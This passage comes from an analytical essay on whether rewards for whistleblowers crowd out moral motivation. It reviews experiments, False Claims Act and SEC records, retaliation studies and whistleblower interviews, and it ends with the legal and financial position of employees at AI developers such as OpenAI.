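After a talk by a nurse, the students went to one of three rooms at random. In each, they could agree to the health examination that new donors must pass. One group received no payment for it and another received 50 kronor, about $7. The third group could keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

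| Agreed to the examination | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor to keep or give to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students (262) | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women (153) | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men (109) | About a third | About a third | About a third |

The overall fall from 43 to 33 percent was not statistically significant. With fewer than 90 students per group on average, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 24 percentage points to a rise of about 4. The fall among women was significant, but Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to compare men and women, and they warn that another difference between the men and women in their sample could explain the result.

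The women were also more willing than the men to donate without pay. If that reflects stronger moral motivation, the payment discouraged the more strongly motivated group and did not affect the other. Crowding out would produce this pattern, but willingness to donate without pay is a rough measure of moral motivation, and the groups were small.

Students in the second group could also have given their 50 kronor away afterwards, so if payment had simply weakened their inner motive to help, adding the charity option should have changed little. Mellström and Johannesson think the option let people show they were not helping for the money, as Bénabou and Tirole's model would suggest. No student in the second group gave the payment as a reason for refusing, but people who want to look generous are unlikely to give that reason.

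An authority could similarly let whistleblowers direct their reward to charity. This might satisfy both people who object to profiting from a colleague's punishment and people who worry about looking greedy. Neither Fiorin nor Mellström and Johannesson tested this option for reports of wrongdoing.

The economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim later ran larger trials with gift cards for blood donors. Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011) describes such incentives as a useful way to bring in blood when it is most needed. Titmuss had also feared that payment would lower blood quality, but the trials showed no decline. Crowding out appeared in one unusual situation, where donors who got a surprise gift card after giving blood were less likely to give again. The card came too late to affect that donation, but it may have changed how they saw it. This matters less for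 whistleblowers, since few people report serious wrongdoing more than once, although colleagues who hear about an award may also start to see reporting differently.

These results make it hard to argue that payment generally destroys the motive to do good. But they don't settle how payment affects that motive when the good deed hurts someone. Unlike a blood donor who accepts a gift card for helping someone, a teacher who accepts phone credit for naming a colleague has been paid for getting that colleague punished.

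### Paying people to accept nuclear waste

Accepting a nuclear waste site is closer to reporting in this respect, because a resident who agrees to one exposes her neighbours to risk as well as herself. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) challenged an assumption they found in the work of the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, that money simply adds to people's altruism. They asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a site in their community, first without payment and then with it. In one survey of 305 residents, the offer of money cut acceptance from 50.8 to 24.6 percent. In another, of 206, acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

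These falls are larger than Fiorin's, but the residents were only answering a questionnaire, and some may have wanted to look principled to the interviewer. In 2022, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about payment from a randomised experiment that also used hypothetical choices. The prospect of a nearby waste site made people less willing to accept nuclear power, and financial incentives may have helped overcome this resistance.

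The evidence on the size of the payment is also mixed. Mellström and Johannesson note that the amount offered made no significant difference to the Swiss residents. They contrast this with experiments by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which Israeli pupils collected less for charity when they were paid a small amount, but higher payments appeared to improve performance. A large enough reward will make up for the motivation it destroys if whistleblowers respond like the pupils, but raising the reward will not help if they respond like the Swiss residents.

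The Swiss payment was large, about six weeks' average salary every year according to Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013). But the payments that people actually received, in Afghanistan and Gothenburg, were worth a few dollars, so neither experiment shows what a conscientious employee would do if offered a reward large enough to replace her salary.

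## Records of reward programmes and of retaliation

For decades, the United States has offered whistleblowers rewards the size of a salary, which the field experiments could not do. Private whistleblowers filed 12,643 lawsuits under the False Claims Act from 1987 to 2018 and received more than $7 billion, according to Justice Department figures cited in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021). Researchers can use records like these to study whether people report more after a reward goes up, and whether the government wins more cases.

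These records leave out everyone who kept quiet, and they rarely show why anyone spoke up. If a reward attracts 30 people who want the money and puts off 20 who would have reported out of conscience, the court files contain ten more lawsuits. A programme could therefore crowd out much moral motivation even as the number of recorded lawsuits rises.

The number of reports also depends on how much wrongdoing there is. If 100 companies cheat and employees report 20 percent of them, there are 20 reports. If a reward raises the share reported to 30 percent and deters 40 of the companies from cheating, there are 18. A regulator that judged the programme by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

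A weak response to a reward may also mean that few people have heard of it. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) write that employees often don't know about regulators' programmes, doubt that the regulator will investigate, and fear retaliation. Regulators increasingly issue press releases to deal with these problems.

### Industries with and without rewards

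Researchers can work around the missing motives by comparing employees who could earn a reward with employees who could not. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) did this for large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They started with shareholder lawsuits against companies with more than $750 million in assets. After removing suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, they had 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004.

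The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the fraud to light. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower.

Managers or boards revealed 64 of the frauds themselves. Of the other 152, employees exposed 26, or 17 percent, which was more than any other group. Auditors exposed 16 and the SEC 10. (In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues had put the employees' share at 19 percent, so the figures that other writers quote vary.)

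The government pays for a large part of American healthcare, so a healthcare employee who discovers fraud has a much better chance of a False Claims Act reward than one in most other industries.

| | Healthcare | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds that managers and boards did not reveal | 17 | 135 |
| Exposed by an employee | 7 (41%) | 19 (14%) |

The difference of 27 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. But there were only 17 healthcare frauds, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 51 points.

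Healthcare workers may also report more because fraud in a hospital troubles them more than fraud in a software company. Conscience would then explain the difference, and money might play no part. Bowen, Call and Rajgopal had found more whistleblowing in "sensitive" industries such as healthcare, oil and banking, so Dyck and colleagues checked whether employees in regulated industries generally exposed more frauds. They found no sign of this, and the healthcare difference remained.

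This check is better at ruling out an effect of regulation than an effect of conscience, because the regulated group included banks, telephone companies and power companies. A bank clerk may not feel the same way about false accounts as a nurse does about false treatment records.

Another possible explanation was that healthcare companies have fewer layers of management, so more employees can see what executives are doing. Employees exposed fewer frauds in industries with more layers, but the healthcare difference was just as large after accounting for this.

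The individual cases complicate the comparison. The seven healthcare cases apparently include HealthSouth, where the whistleblower, a vice president, did not sue for a reward. He may have hoped to limit his own legal liability, and he received a 27-month prison sentence. The seven also seem to include Columbia/HCA and Olsten, where the same executive exposed both frauds, so the cases apparently did not each have a different whistleblower.

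Whistleblowers in the three False Claims Act cases that had paid out received an average of $46.7 million. Dyck and colleagues concluded that governments should also offer rewards for exposing other kinds of corporate fraud, and the SEC's programme has done so since 2011. But such large rewards make the comparison a poor test of crowding out. In the theory described earlier, a large enough reward increases reporting even if it destroys all moral motivation, and tens of millions of dollars would be large enough for almost anyone.

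### What happened when courts raised the rewards

Dey and colleagues compared regions instead of industries. The False Claims Act is a national law, but regional appeals courts interpret it, and three of their rulings made whistleblowers' lawsuits more lucrative in their regions. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit decided that the Justice Department could not block a settlement in a case it had declined to join. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit let whistleblowers recover more than they had first claimed. In 2007 the Seventh Circuit upheld penalties far larger than the government's losses.

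Dey and colleagues used 5,138 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 to measure how much the affected districts changed after each ruling, then subtracted the change in other districts over the same years. The subtraction removes any national trend, such as growing public awareness of the law.

The rulings raised the number of lawsuits by 6.9 percent, or roughly one extra lawsuit every five years in the average district, which received 2.9 a year. The Justice Department also investigated for 36.5 percent longer. The share of lawsuits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3 percentage points. Dey and colleagues take the longer investigations as a sign that the information was more valuable, because the department can drop a bad case quickly.

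Most of the effect probably came from whistleblowers and their lawyers, rather than from the department working harder because it had more to win. Fraud cases that the department had started itself, without a whistleblower, changed significantly less after the rulings.

It is less clear that the extra lawsuits were better than the others. On average, 18.5 percent of a district's lawsuits settled. If a ruling turns 100 lawsuits into 107 and raises the settled share to 21.5 percent, the number of settlements rises from 18.5 to 23. The seven extra lawsuits would have brought four or five extra settlements, a success rate of about 65 percent. The people persuaded by the extra money are unlikely to have had so much better evidence than everyone else. Some lawsuits that whistleblowers would have filed anyway must also have become more likely to settle, perhaps because their lawyers put in more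 work. The 1994 ruling also made settling easier by removing the department's veto.

Part of the improvement may come from how the average was calculated. The 18.5 percent is an average over districts and years, and it is well below the share of all lawsuits that settled, which was a little under 30 percent. This suggests that a district's year without lawsuits was counted as zero percent settled. If so, adding one lawsuit in such a year would raise the average even if that lawsuit was no better than the rest.

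Whether or not the quality of lawsuits changed, people filed more of them when they stood to earn more. This is good evidence that money influences reporting when real careers and court cases are involved. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that rewards crowd out moral motivation, because the modern reward had existed since 1986. Anyone who thought it wrong to take money for reporting, or who feared looking greedy, already had that concern before the rulings. The rulings only made a large reward larger, while in theory crowding out is mainly a risk when a reward is introduced or kept small.

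The rulings did not make whistleblowers less likely to report internally first. The estimate is fairly precise, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. This supports Iwasaki's survey-based view that rewards reduce internal reporting less than people fear.

Dey and colleagues found that 897 of 1,666 employee whistleblowers, or 54 percent, had gone to their employers first. The share was above 80 percent in the small counts described earlier, but Dey and colleagues included only people whose court documents clearly mentioned an internal report. Almost 90 percent of the lawsuits filed without this step included no reason for skipping it. In the rest, the reason was usually fear of retaliation.

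### Whether rewards breed false reports

Critics of rewards argue that money tempts people to invent or exaggerate wrongdoing, and the low rate of settlement seems to support them. In a 2019 draft, Dey and colleagues wrote that this low rate raised the concern that rewards trigger many meritless allegations. By 2021 they argued that the evidence did not support this concern, because the share of successful lawsuits had risen with the rewards.

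Both statements can be true, since most lawsuits under the Act may well be weak for reasons other than the reward. A lawsuit can fail because the whistleblower is lying, has made an honest mistake, or is right but can't prove it. Critics usually mean only the first, and court records don't separate the three. A settlement doesn't prove that the allegation was true either, since a company may pay to avoid bad publicity.

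Dyck and colleagues tested the charge that rewards lead to more frivolous suits, counting a suit as frivolous if a judge dismissed it or it settled for less than $3 million. By their count, 13 of 30 suits against healthcare companies (43 percent) were frivolous, compared with 272 of 471 against other companies (58 percent). They concluded that rewards had not increased frivolous suits.

This difference could be due to chance. A bigger problem is that the suits came from shareholders, whose lawyers tend to sue whenever a share price drops. An employee who lied to the Justice Department hoping for a reward would not normally appear in these numbers.

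The appeals-court rulings are a better test of whether larger rewards mainly attract liars. The Justice Department dropped fewer cases early and joined a larger share of them, the opposite of what we would expect if they did. Even if the improvement in quality was partly arithmetical, there is no sign of a large increase in worthless claims.

That result may depend on how hard it is to sue under the False Claims Act, which also bars lawsuits that copy earlier ones. Casey and Niblett would expect an agency that makes it easy to send tips to receive more uninformative ones. Fiorin paid for unchecked reports in Afghanistan and found no loss of accuracy, but the study could have missed a moderate loss.

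People who make this charge also tend to confuse greed with dishonesty. A bookkeeper who reports a fraud only for the money may have copies of every false invoice, while a colleague who acts purely out of conscience may have misread the accounts. A regulator has good reason to check both reports, and can infer little from the bookkeeper's motive about what it will find.

### Whether companies commit less fraud

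If rewards work, they should deter some fraud. Heemin Lee studied companies exposed to state versions of the False Claims Act and companies subject to the SEC's programme. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, she found that the threat of whistleblowing under the state laws made accounting fraud 7 percent less likely, and that the SEC programme had a similar effect.

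If the 7 percent is a proportion of the existing risk, then about 93 of every 100 companies that would have committed fraud would still do so. The effect is modest, but a single large fraud can cost investors billions of dollars.

The SEC programme introduced rewards and stronger protection together, so its effect could have come from either or both. Lee left out the natural comparison, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects whistleblowers without paying them.

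An executive considering fraud can also be deterred by the belief that somebody in the accounts department might report it, whatever that person's motive. A reward that discourages two conscientious accountants from reporting but makes the executive worry about ten others may therefore reduce fraud, even though it crowds out some moral motivation.

### What reporting costs the whistleblower

Dyck and colleagues found that 82 percent of the employees publicly named as having exposed frauds said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or ended up with very different duties. Several had to leave their industry or home town. The figure comes from only 17 people in famous cases, and someone less prominent, such as a manager at a small supplier, might have fared better or worse.

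In ten of 27 cases, the employee stayed anonymous. By contrast, three-quarters of the journalists who broke the news of a fraud signed their articles, and their careers went slightly better than those of colleagues in similar jobs. Employees evidently did not expect the same recognition. This matters for image motivation, because a reward can damage a whistleblower's good name only if reporting would otherwise have earned her one.

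Even auditors, whose job is to check a company's accounts, could suffer for exposing a fraud. Half of the 16 auditing firms that did so lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of firms whose client's fraud was exposed in some other way. Exposing fraud did not clearly help auditors win new clients either.

Dey and colleagues studied far more employees. The table shows how employers treated the 897 who had reported internally before suing, according to the whistleblowers' lawsuits.

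| Employer's response to the whistleblower | Share |
|---|---|
| Dismissal | 37% |
| Harassment | 16% |
| Threats | 10% |
| Demotion | 6% |
| No retaliation | 20% |

Whistleblowers who sued alleged that their employer ignored the problem in 60 percent of cases and opened an investigation in only 6 percent. Companies that listened and fixed the problem seldom ended up in court, so the figures include few of them. The figures also leave out lawsuits that remain secret because the whistleblower still works for the company and has persuaded the judge to keep the file closed. This omission makes retaliation look more common than it is.

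Dey and colleagues also found 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, these people had spent 1.1 years between jobs. The next job was as good as the old one or better for 52 percent and worse for 10 percent, while 21 percent had become self-employed. The rest of the profiles were unclear. People whose careers have collapsed may not keep an online profile, so this group has probably done better than most whistleblowers.

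To estimate lost income, the study matched 86 whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age who had similar jobs at the same company. After the lawsuit, the whistleblowers lived in neighbourhoods where the median income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower, a difference of about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They were also more likely to have debts that ended in court judgments or claims on their property, especially in the first year. The two groups did not clearly differ in bankruptcy, divorce or criminal records.

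Neighbourhood income is a rough substitute for a person's own, since someone who loses half her salary but keeps her house would seem to have lost nothing. Dey et al. also could not observe depression or anxiety, and did not know whether the matched colleagues had seen the fraud. Ideally, they would have compared whistleblowers with colleagues who saw it and kept quiet.

### What a reward is worth in advance

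Against these losses, Dey and colleagues set an expected reward of about $140,000. They multiplied the chance of a settlement by the average settlement and by the whistleblower's usual share:

18.5% × $3.8 million × 20% ≈ $140,000

This amount would cover an income loss of $6,500 a year for more than 20 years, but only about two years without work for the average whistleblower, who had earned about $75,000 a year. The estimate could be too low. If whistleblowers received more than $7 billion from 12,643 lawsuits, the average was about $550,000 per lawsuit.

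Neither average describes a typical whistleblower, because more than 70 percent of the lawsuits with court records ended without a settlement. Most people who sued presumably received nothing, and a few became rich. Those who received a reward waited four years on average. A nurse cannot pay a mortgage with money that is uncertain and years away, so conscientious people with little money may stay silent even when a programme is generous on average.

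The SEC publishes the number of tips it receives and the number of awards it makes each year. Dividing awards by tips does not give a whistleblower's chance of payment, because most of a year's awards go to people who reported years earlier.

If awards come years after tips, dividing one year's awards by the same year's tips understates the chance of an award when the number of tips is rising and overstates it when the number is falling. In an invented example, one tip in 50 earns an award, always after five years. If the SEC received 5,000 tips five years ago and 20,000 this year, it makes 100 awards this year. Dividing 100 by 20,000 gives 0.5 percent, although the true chance is 2 percent.

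The number of tips or awards also differs from the number of people, since one person may send hundreds of tips and several people may share the award for one case. The average covers both an accountant who has copied the false ledgers and a stranger who has read a rumour online, and the accountant's chance of an award is surely much higher than average.

A better estimate would come from following everyone who sent a tip in a given year until all their cases were over, then grouping them by the quality of their evidence. It would still leave out people who considered reporting and decided against it.

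The average SEC award was about $4.8 million up to 2022, but this average includes only whistleblowers who received one. With the hypothetical 2 percent chance of receiving an award, the expected award would be $96,000 before any lawyer's fee. An employee who has read only about the winners may greatly overestimate what she stands to gain.

### Legal protection and unemployment benefits

Records also offer some evidence on protecting whistleblowers without paying them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened legal protection for employees of listed companies who reported fraud. Employees exposed 21 of 114 frauds (18 percent) before the Act and 5 of 38 (13 percent) after it. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protection had helped.

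With numbers this small, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 18 percentage points to a rise of about 8. The employees' share would also have fallen if they had exposed as many frauds as before while others exposed more. Auditors did expose more, and their share rose from 6 to 24 percent. New standards had just given auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had frightened the profession. Dyck and colleagues could not separate the effects of these changes, so the increase in the auditors' share may not show that a clear duty works better than protection.

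They give several reasons why protection might achieve little. A law can save a whistleblower's job without making her colleagues speak to her or her boss promote her, and it doesn't help her if exposing the fraud bankrupts the company.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly whatever the reason for losing it. After an increase, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, as one would expect if fear of dismissal had been keeping people quiet.

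The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. A seminar summary of the research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, adds that the higher benefits had not caused more misconduct. It estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 percent.

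This figure is not directly comparable with the 6.9 percent from the appeals-court rulings, so the two do not show that protection works five times as well as money. The 6.9 percent was observed after the rulings raised rewards by a limited amount, whereas the 36.9 percent is a projection for a perfect law that no country has. The two studies also cover different kinds of wrongdoing.

Unemployment benefits may have worked where Sarbanes-Oxley apparently did not because a dismissed worker can collect them without first winning a case against her employer. They also avoid the problems that rewards create for people who report out of conscience. A worker who lost her job for reporting a faulty machine gets the same benefit as one whose factory closed, so nobody can suspect that she reported for the money.

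This fits the prediction that making reporting less risky helps people who want to report but are afraid to. It does not show that those people had strong moral motivation, since nobody measured it. A worker who complains about an unguarded saw may want to protect her colleagues, herself or both.

No reward was offered for these safety complaints. The closest case of a government paying for reports of unsafe practice is the US vehicle safety programme, which gave its first award, of more than $24 million, to an engineer at Hyundai. This is comparable to awards in large fraud cases, so a reward for reporting danger need not be small. But we cannot tell from a single award whether the engineer would have reported without it, or how many other engineers noticed a defect and kept quiet.

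## Who real whistleblowers are and why they say they reported

Court files and award records seldom show why people reported, so some researchers have asked whistleblowers directly. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act, 22 of whom had worked for the company they sued. The 26 were among 42 whistleblowers in 17 cases, settled between January 2001 and March 2009, that the researchers found with help from the Justice Department. In most of the cases, a company had promoted a drug for unapproved uses or misled the government about prices.

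All 26 had received a reward. After tax and lawyers' fees, the amounts ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, but all 26 people said the money had not motivated the lawsuit. Their stated motives fell into four groups, and some people gave more than one.

| Motive | What it meant to them | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | They could not live with taking part in something wrong | 11 |
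| Justice | They felt a duty to hold offenders to account | 7 |
| Altruism or public safety | They worried about patients or the public | 7 |
| Self-preservation | They feared taking the blame for the fraud | 5 |

Self-preservation is a separate motive from morality and money. The economists' simple rule includes what an employee may lose by reporting, but these five people also thought they might lose a lot by staying silent, and one wondered about being arrested.

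The same person had also been afraid that the drug would kill somebody, and doubted having the courage to report something like "a cream for diaper rash". This fits Feldman and Lobel's finding that moral motivation depends on the offence as well as the person. (One of the 17 cases did in fact concern a cream for nappy rash, and somebody reported that too.)

### Objecting to a fraud and suing over it

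These people's actions before they sued are the best evidence that they meant what they said. Eleven of the 26 at first refused to take part in the scheme, and some fell behind colleagues whose sales the scheme had boosted. Most of the insiders also complained internally, which earns no reward. Twelve of the 22 insiders were told to drop the matter and follow orders.

Only six of the 26 had set out to bring a *qui tam* suit. The others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had friends or relatives who urged them to sue. If these accounts are accurate, the reward can't be why most of them first objected to the fraud, though it may still have helped persuade them to sue.

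Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010), by lawyers who defend drug companies, mocks the idea that anyone files a lawsuit by accident and calls the researchers credulous for reporting that the whistleblowers had such pure motives. The lawyers argue that if the whistleblowers really didn't care about the money, the government wasted millions by paying them. The lawyers have an obvious interest, though they point out that Kesselheim had been an expert witness against the drug company Merck.

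Rewards can matter even when a whistleblower is not motivated by money, because they can also influence other people. A lawyer who expects to be paid out of the reward has a reason to suggest a fraud suit to a client who came in about a dismissal. A reward may also attract other whistleblowers who do want the money.

The lawyers are right that the denials prove little. Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge that people may have given answers that made them look good, or misremembered what they had felt years earlier. The 16 people they did not interview may also have differed from those they did. If all 16 had sued for the money, the interviews would have missed a financial motive in 38 percent of the whistleblowers in these cases.

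### What the lawsuits were like

The cases took an average of 4.9 years. Fifteen of the 26 whistleblowers actively helped with the investigation, for instance by copying files or secretly recording their colleagues. One described meeting an FBI agent in a parked car at seven in the morning to be fitted with a recorder for a meeting at eight.

Eighteen of the 22 insiders said their company had pressured them. Some lost their jobs, and others were given worse sales territories. Four described inducements to keep quiet, such as a promotion or money. At least eight suffered severe financial harm, including one who lost two houses, several cars and a pension fund. Thirteen of the whistleblowers had health problems they blamed on stress. None of the four outsiders reported comparable trouble.

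Most of the whistleblowers thought their reward was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers, and the general feeling was that it hadn't been worth it. Even so, 22 of the 26 believed they had done something important. A person can report out of conscience and still feel underpaid if she thinks of the reward as compensation for what she lost.

### Thirty well-known cases

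*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a wider range of people and aims to help governments design a whistleblower reward programme for AI. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and include fraud, safety violations and leaks from intelligence agencies. The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his forties with a mid-level or senior job in a large organisation.

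Beri spent one and a half to three hours on most cases, reading interviews and news reports to work out what motivated each person.

| Motive | Present | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 26 (87%) | 4 |
| A grudge | 10 (33%) | 9 |
| Money | 8 (27%) | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 (27%) | 3 |
| Social standing | 1 (3%) | 10 |

Many of the 30 whistleblowers had several motives. Between 2 and 11 acted for moral reasons alone, depending on how one treats the unclear cases. At least 10 had a grudge, but no case clearly lacked a moral motive, so people with a grudge can evidently also act for moral reasons.

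Beri and Baker's 27 percent counts everyone who expected to gain money, including the whistleblowers who expected it from their own employer, and only five people expected money from anyone else. The figure therefore does not measure the share of people who respond to rewards. Only four of the 30 used an official route that could have paid them. Three sued under the False Claims Act, and the fourth, John Barnett, filed a retaliation claim, which offers compensation rather than a reward. A reward could hardly have motivated the other 26, because their routes did not offer one.

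Money may have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Madoff's fraud. He was an outsider, so he isn't a whistleblower in the sense used here.

Because the whistleblowers in the sample are famous, they probably look more moral than whistleblowers in general. Journalists like a story with a named hero, and an accountant who quietly sends documents to the SEC and collects an award is unlikely to have a Wikipedia page. Only four of the 30 are known to have sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to how they chose their cases.

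They tried to correct for flattering accounts by comparing several sources for each case and by looking at colleagues who had stayed silent. They also note that their result agrees with the interviews of drug company whistleblowers. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because both studies included only successful whistleblowers and relied heavily on what they said about themselves.

### The selection problem

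Studying only people who reported would be a problem even if every whistleblower told the truth. Suppose that 100 employees see the same fraud and no reward is available. Twenty of them have strong moral motivation, and ten of these report. The other 80 have weak moral motivation, and none report. A researcher who interviews the ten whistleblowers will find that every one acted out of conscience.

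The researcher will find this whatever a reward would have done:

| What a reward would do | Whistleblowers with a moral motive, before the reward | Reports with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade 30 of the 80 | 10 of 10 | 40 |
| Change nothing | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| Put off six of the ten whistleblowers | 10 of 10 | 4 |

The interviews therefore can't show whether a reward would quadruple the number of reports or cut it by more than half. Much the same is true of Beri and Baker's cases, since so few of those whistleblowers could have been paid.

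Interviews with people who could earn a reward are more informative in principle. If a reward had persuaded 30 of the 80 to report, then 30 of the 40 whistleblowers would have come forward for the money, and they would say so if they answered honestly. Kesselheim and colleagues studied people in this position, so the main doubt about their result is whether those people answered honestly.

Their study would still miss anyone put off by the reward, because someone who refuses to report for money doesn't file a *qui tam* suit. Under some programmes, such people can instead report and decline the reward. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) mentions a Deutsche Bank employee who turned down a large SEC award. Anyone who worries about looking greedy could do the same, but protecting their reputation this way could cost them a lot of money.

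### Comparing whistleblowers with people who kept quiet

The federal survey that Dungan and colleagues analysed avoids part of this problem because it included people who had seen wrongdoing and told nobody in authority. The government invited 71,970 employees to take part in 2010, and 42,020 responded. About one in ten had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. Most of it was waste, such as a badly managed programme, and about 4 percent involved a danger to public health or safety.

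Concern for others and loyalty had limited effects on whether people reported. Of the observers Dungan and colleagues compared, 57 percent had reported. From that average, one extra point on the scale of concern for others raises the chance of reporting to about 64 percent, while one extra point on the loyalty scale lowers it to about 54 percent.

Employees were also more likely to report if they thought their organisation treated people fairly, or if they understood what bodies such as the inspector general did. They were less likely to report if they tended to doubt their proof or doubt that a problem was serious enough. How much they valued bonuses, promotion and other job benefits made no clear difference.

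Employees who thought their organisation was fair, or whose agency had taught them how to report and what their rights were, more often reported internally than externally. Moral concerns did not clearly predict which they chose, so there was no sign that external reporters were less principled than internal ones.

In a second study, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 American workers about their values and workplaces before mentioning whistleblowing, which made it harder for them to describe their values to fit their conduct. Of 14 factors, only concern for others and loyalty predicted whether the workers said they would report. But the workers expected these two to matter less than most of the other factors, and thought protection, fear of reprisal and a fair organisation would matter most.

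In Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, Dungan suggests that organisations and regulators may want to emphasise ethics and moral courage instead of rewards. The survey can't show that rewards deserve less emphasis, because it did not compare employees who could earn a reward with employees who could not. Conscience could be the best predictor of unpaid reporting even if money would persuade many of those who stayed silent to report.

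The government asked all the employees what would encourage them to report. In the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), 97 percent said it would be important that the activity might endanger lives, while only 16 percent said a cash award would be important. People tend to underestimate how much money affects them, so the true figure may be higher. Even at 16 percent, about 210 of the 1,312 silent observers would have considered a cash award important, if they felt the same way as everyone else. By comparison, 359 people reported outside their agency.

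### What holds committed people back

Beri and Baker also recorded what had discouraged their 30 whistleblowers before they reported. Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43 percent of them, and doubt that anyone would act discouraged at least 40 percent. Both figures could be as high as 83 percent, because the sources often did not mention whether people had these concerns. The prospect of losing friends or standing discouraged at least 47 percent.

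Their fears were often justified. Between 57 and 67 percent of them suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half of them, although it helped at least five.

Retaliation seems to be less common among ordinary whistleblowers. In the federal survey, 43 percent of those who had reported said they had been identified as the source, and about 36 percent of these said they had suffered reprisals or threats in the past year. That is still a large share, and since the survey went only to current employees, it missed most people who had lost their jobs. The proportion had hardly changed since 1992, even though Congress strengthened the law in 1994.

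Doubt that a report will achieve anything may be an even bigger obstacle. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board found that employees cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about unpleasant consequences. The drug company insiders whose managers dismissed their concerns had good reason to doubt this. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the whistleblowers first reported internally, but at least 83 percent made their last report externally.

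Better protection might bring forward some of the people who now keep quiet. Federal employees who said that confidentiality and protection from reprisal would be important to them were less likely to have reported what they saw. Each extra point on the scale of importance multiplied the odds of having reported by 0.85. However, people who have kept quiet may just like to give fear as the reason.

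It is also unclear whether the people who wanted protection had strong moral motivation. Dungan and colleagues tested one interaction, between concern for others and the fairness of the organisation, and did not find an effect. A similar test with the desire for protection would more directly address the theory's prediction that protection helps most when people want to report but have a lot to lose.

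## What employees of AI developers risk and can gain by reporting

An employee who falls out with an AI company may lose more in shares than in salary. Most of the whistleblowers described so far risked future pay. At many leading AI developers, a large part of the pay that staff have already earned is in shares, which they can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that this gives the companies unusual power over staff who want to speak out. (Koch founded a non-profit that advises such people.)

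### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign contracts that banned them from criticising the company. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the ban had no end date and covered even publicly known facts. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

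Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce the terms and said it would drop them from future contracts. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept the money, but he couldn't have known that he would when he refused.

In remarks published in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, he recalled that, apart from any retaliation or financial loss, it had mattered a lot to him and his wife whether they were "actually legally in the clear". In the economists' simple rule, this uncertainty is part of the expected cost of reporting. A reward might have paid his legal bills, but he could have known in advance that he was legally safe only if the law had been clearer.

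In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that prevent employees from voicing such concerns, set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

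OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and in October 2024 it published a policy on how staff can raise concerns. That month, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, promised in its safety policy not to use non-disparagement clauses to keep staff from raising safety concerns in public. These promises have some value, but a company can rewrite its own policy, and employees may find it hard to enforce.

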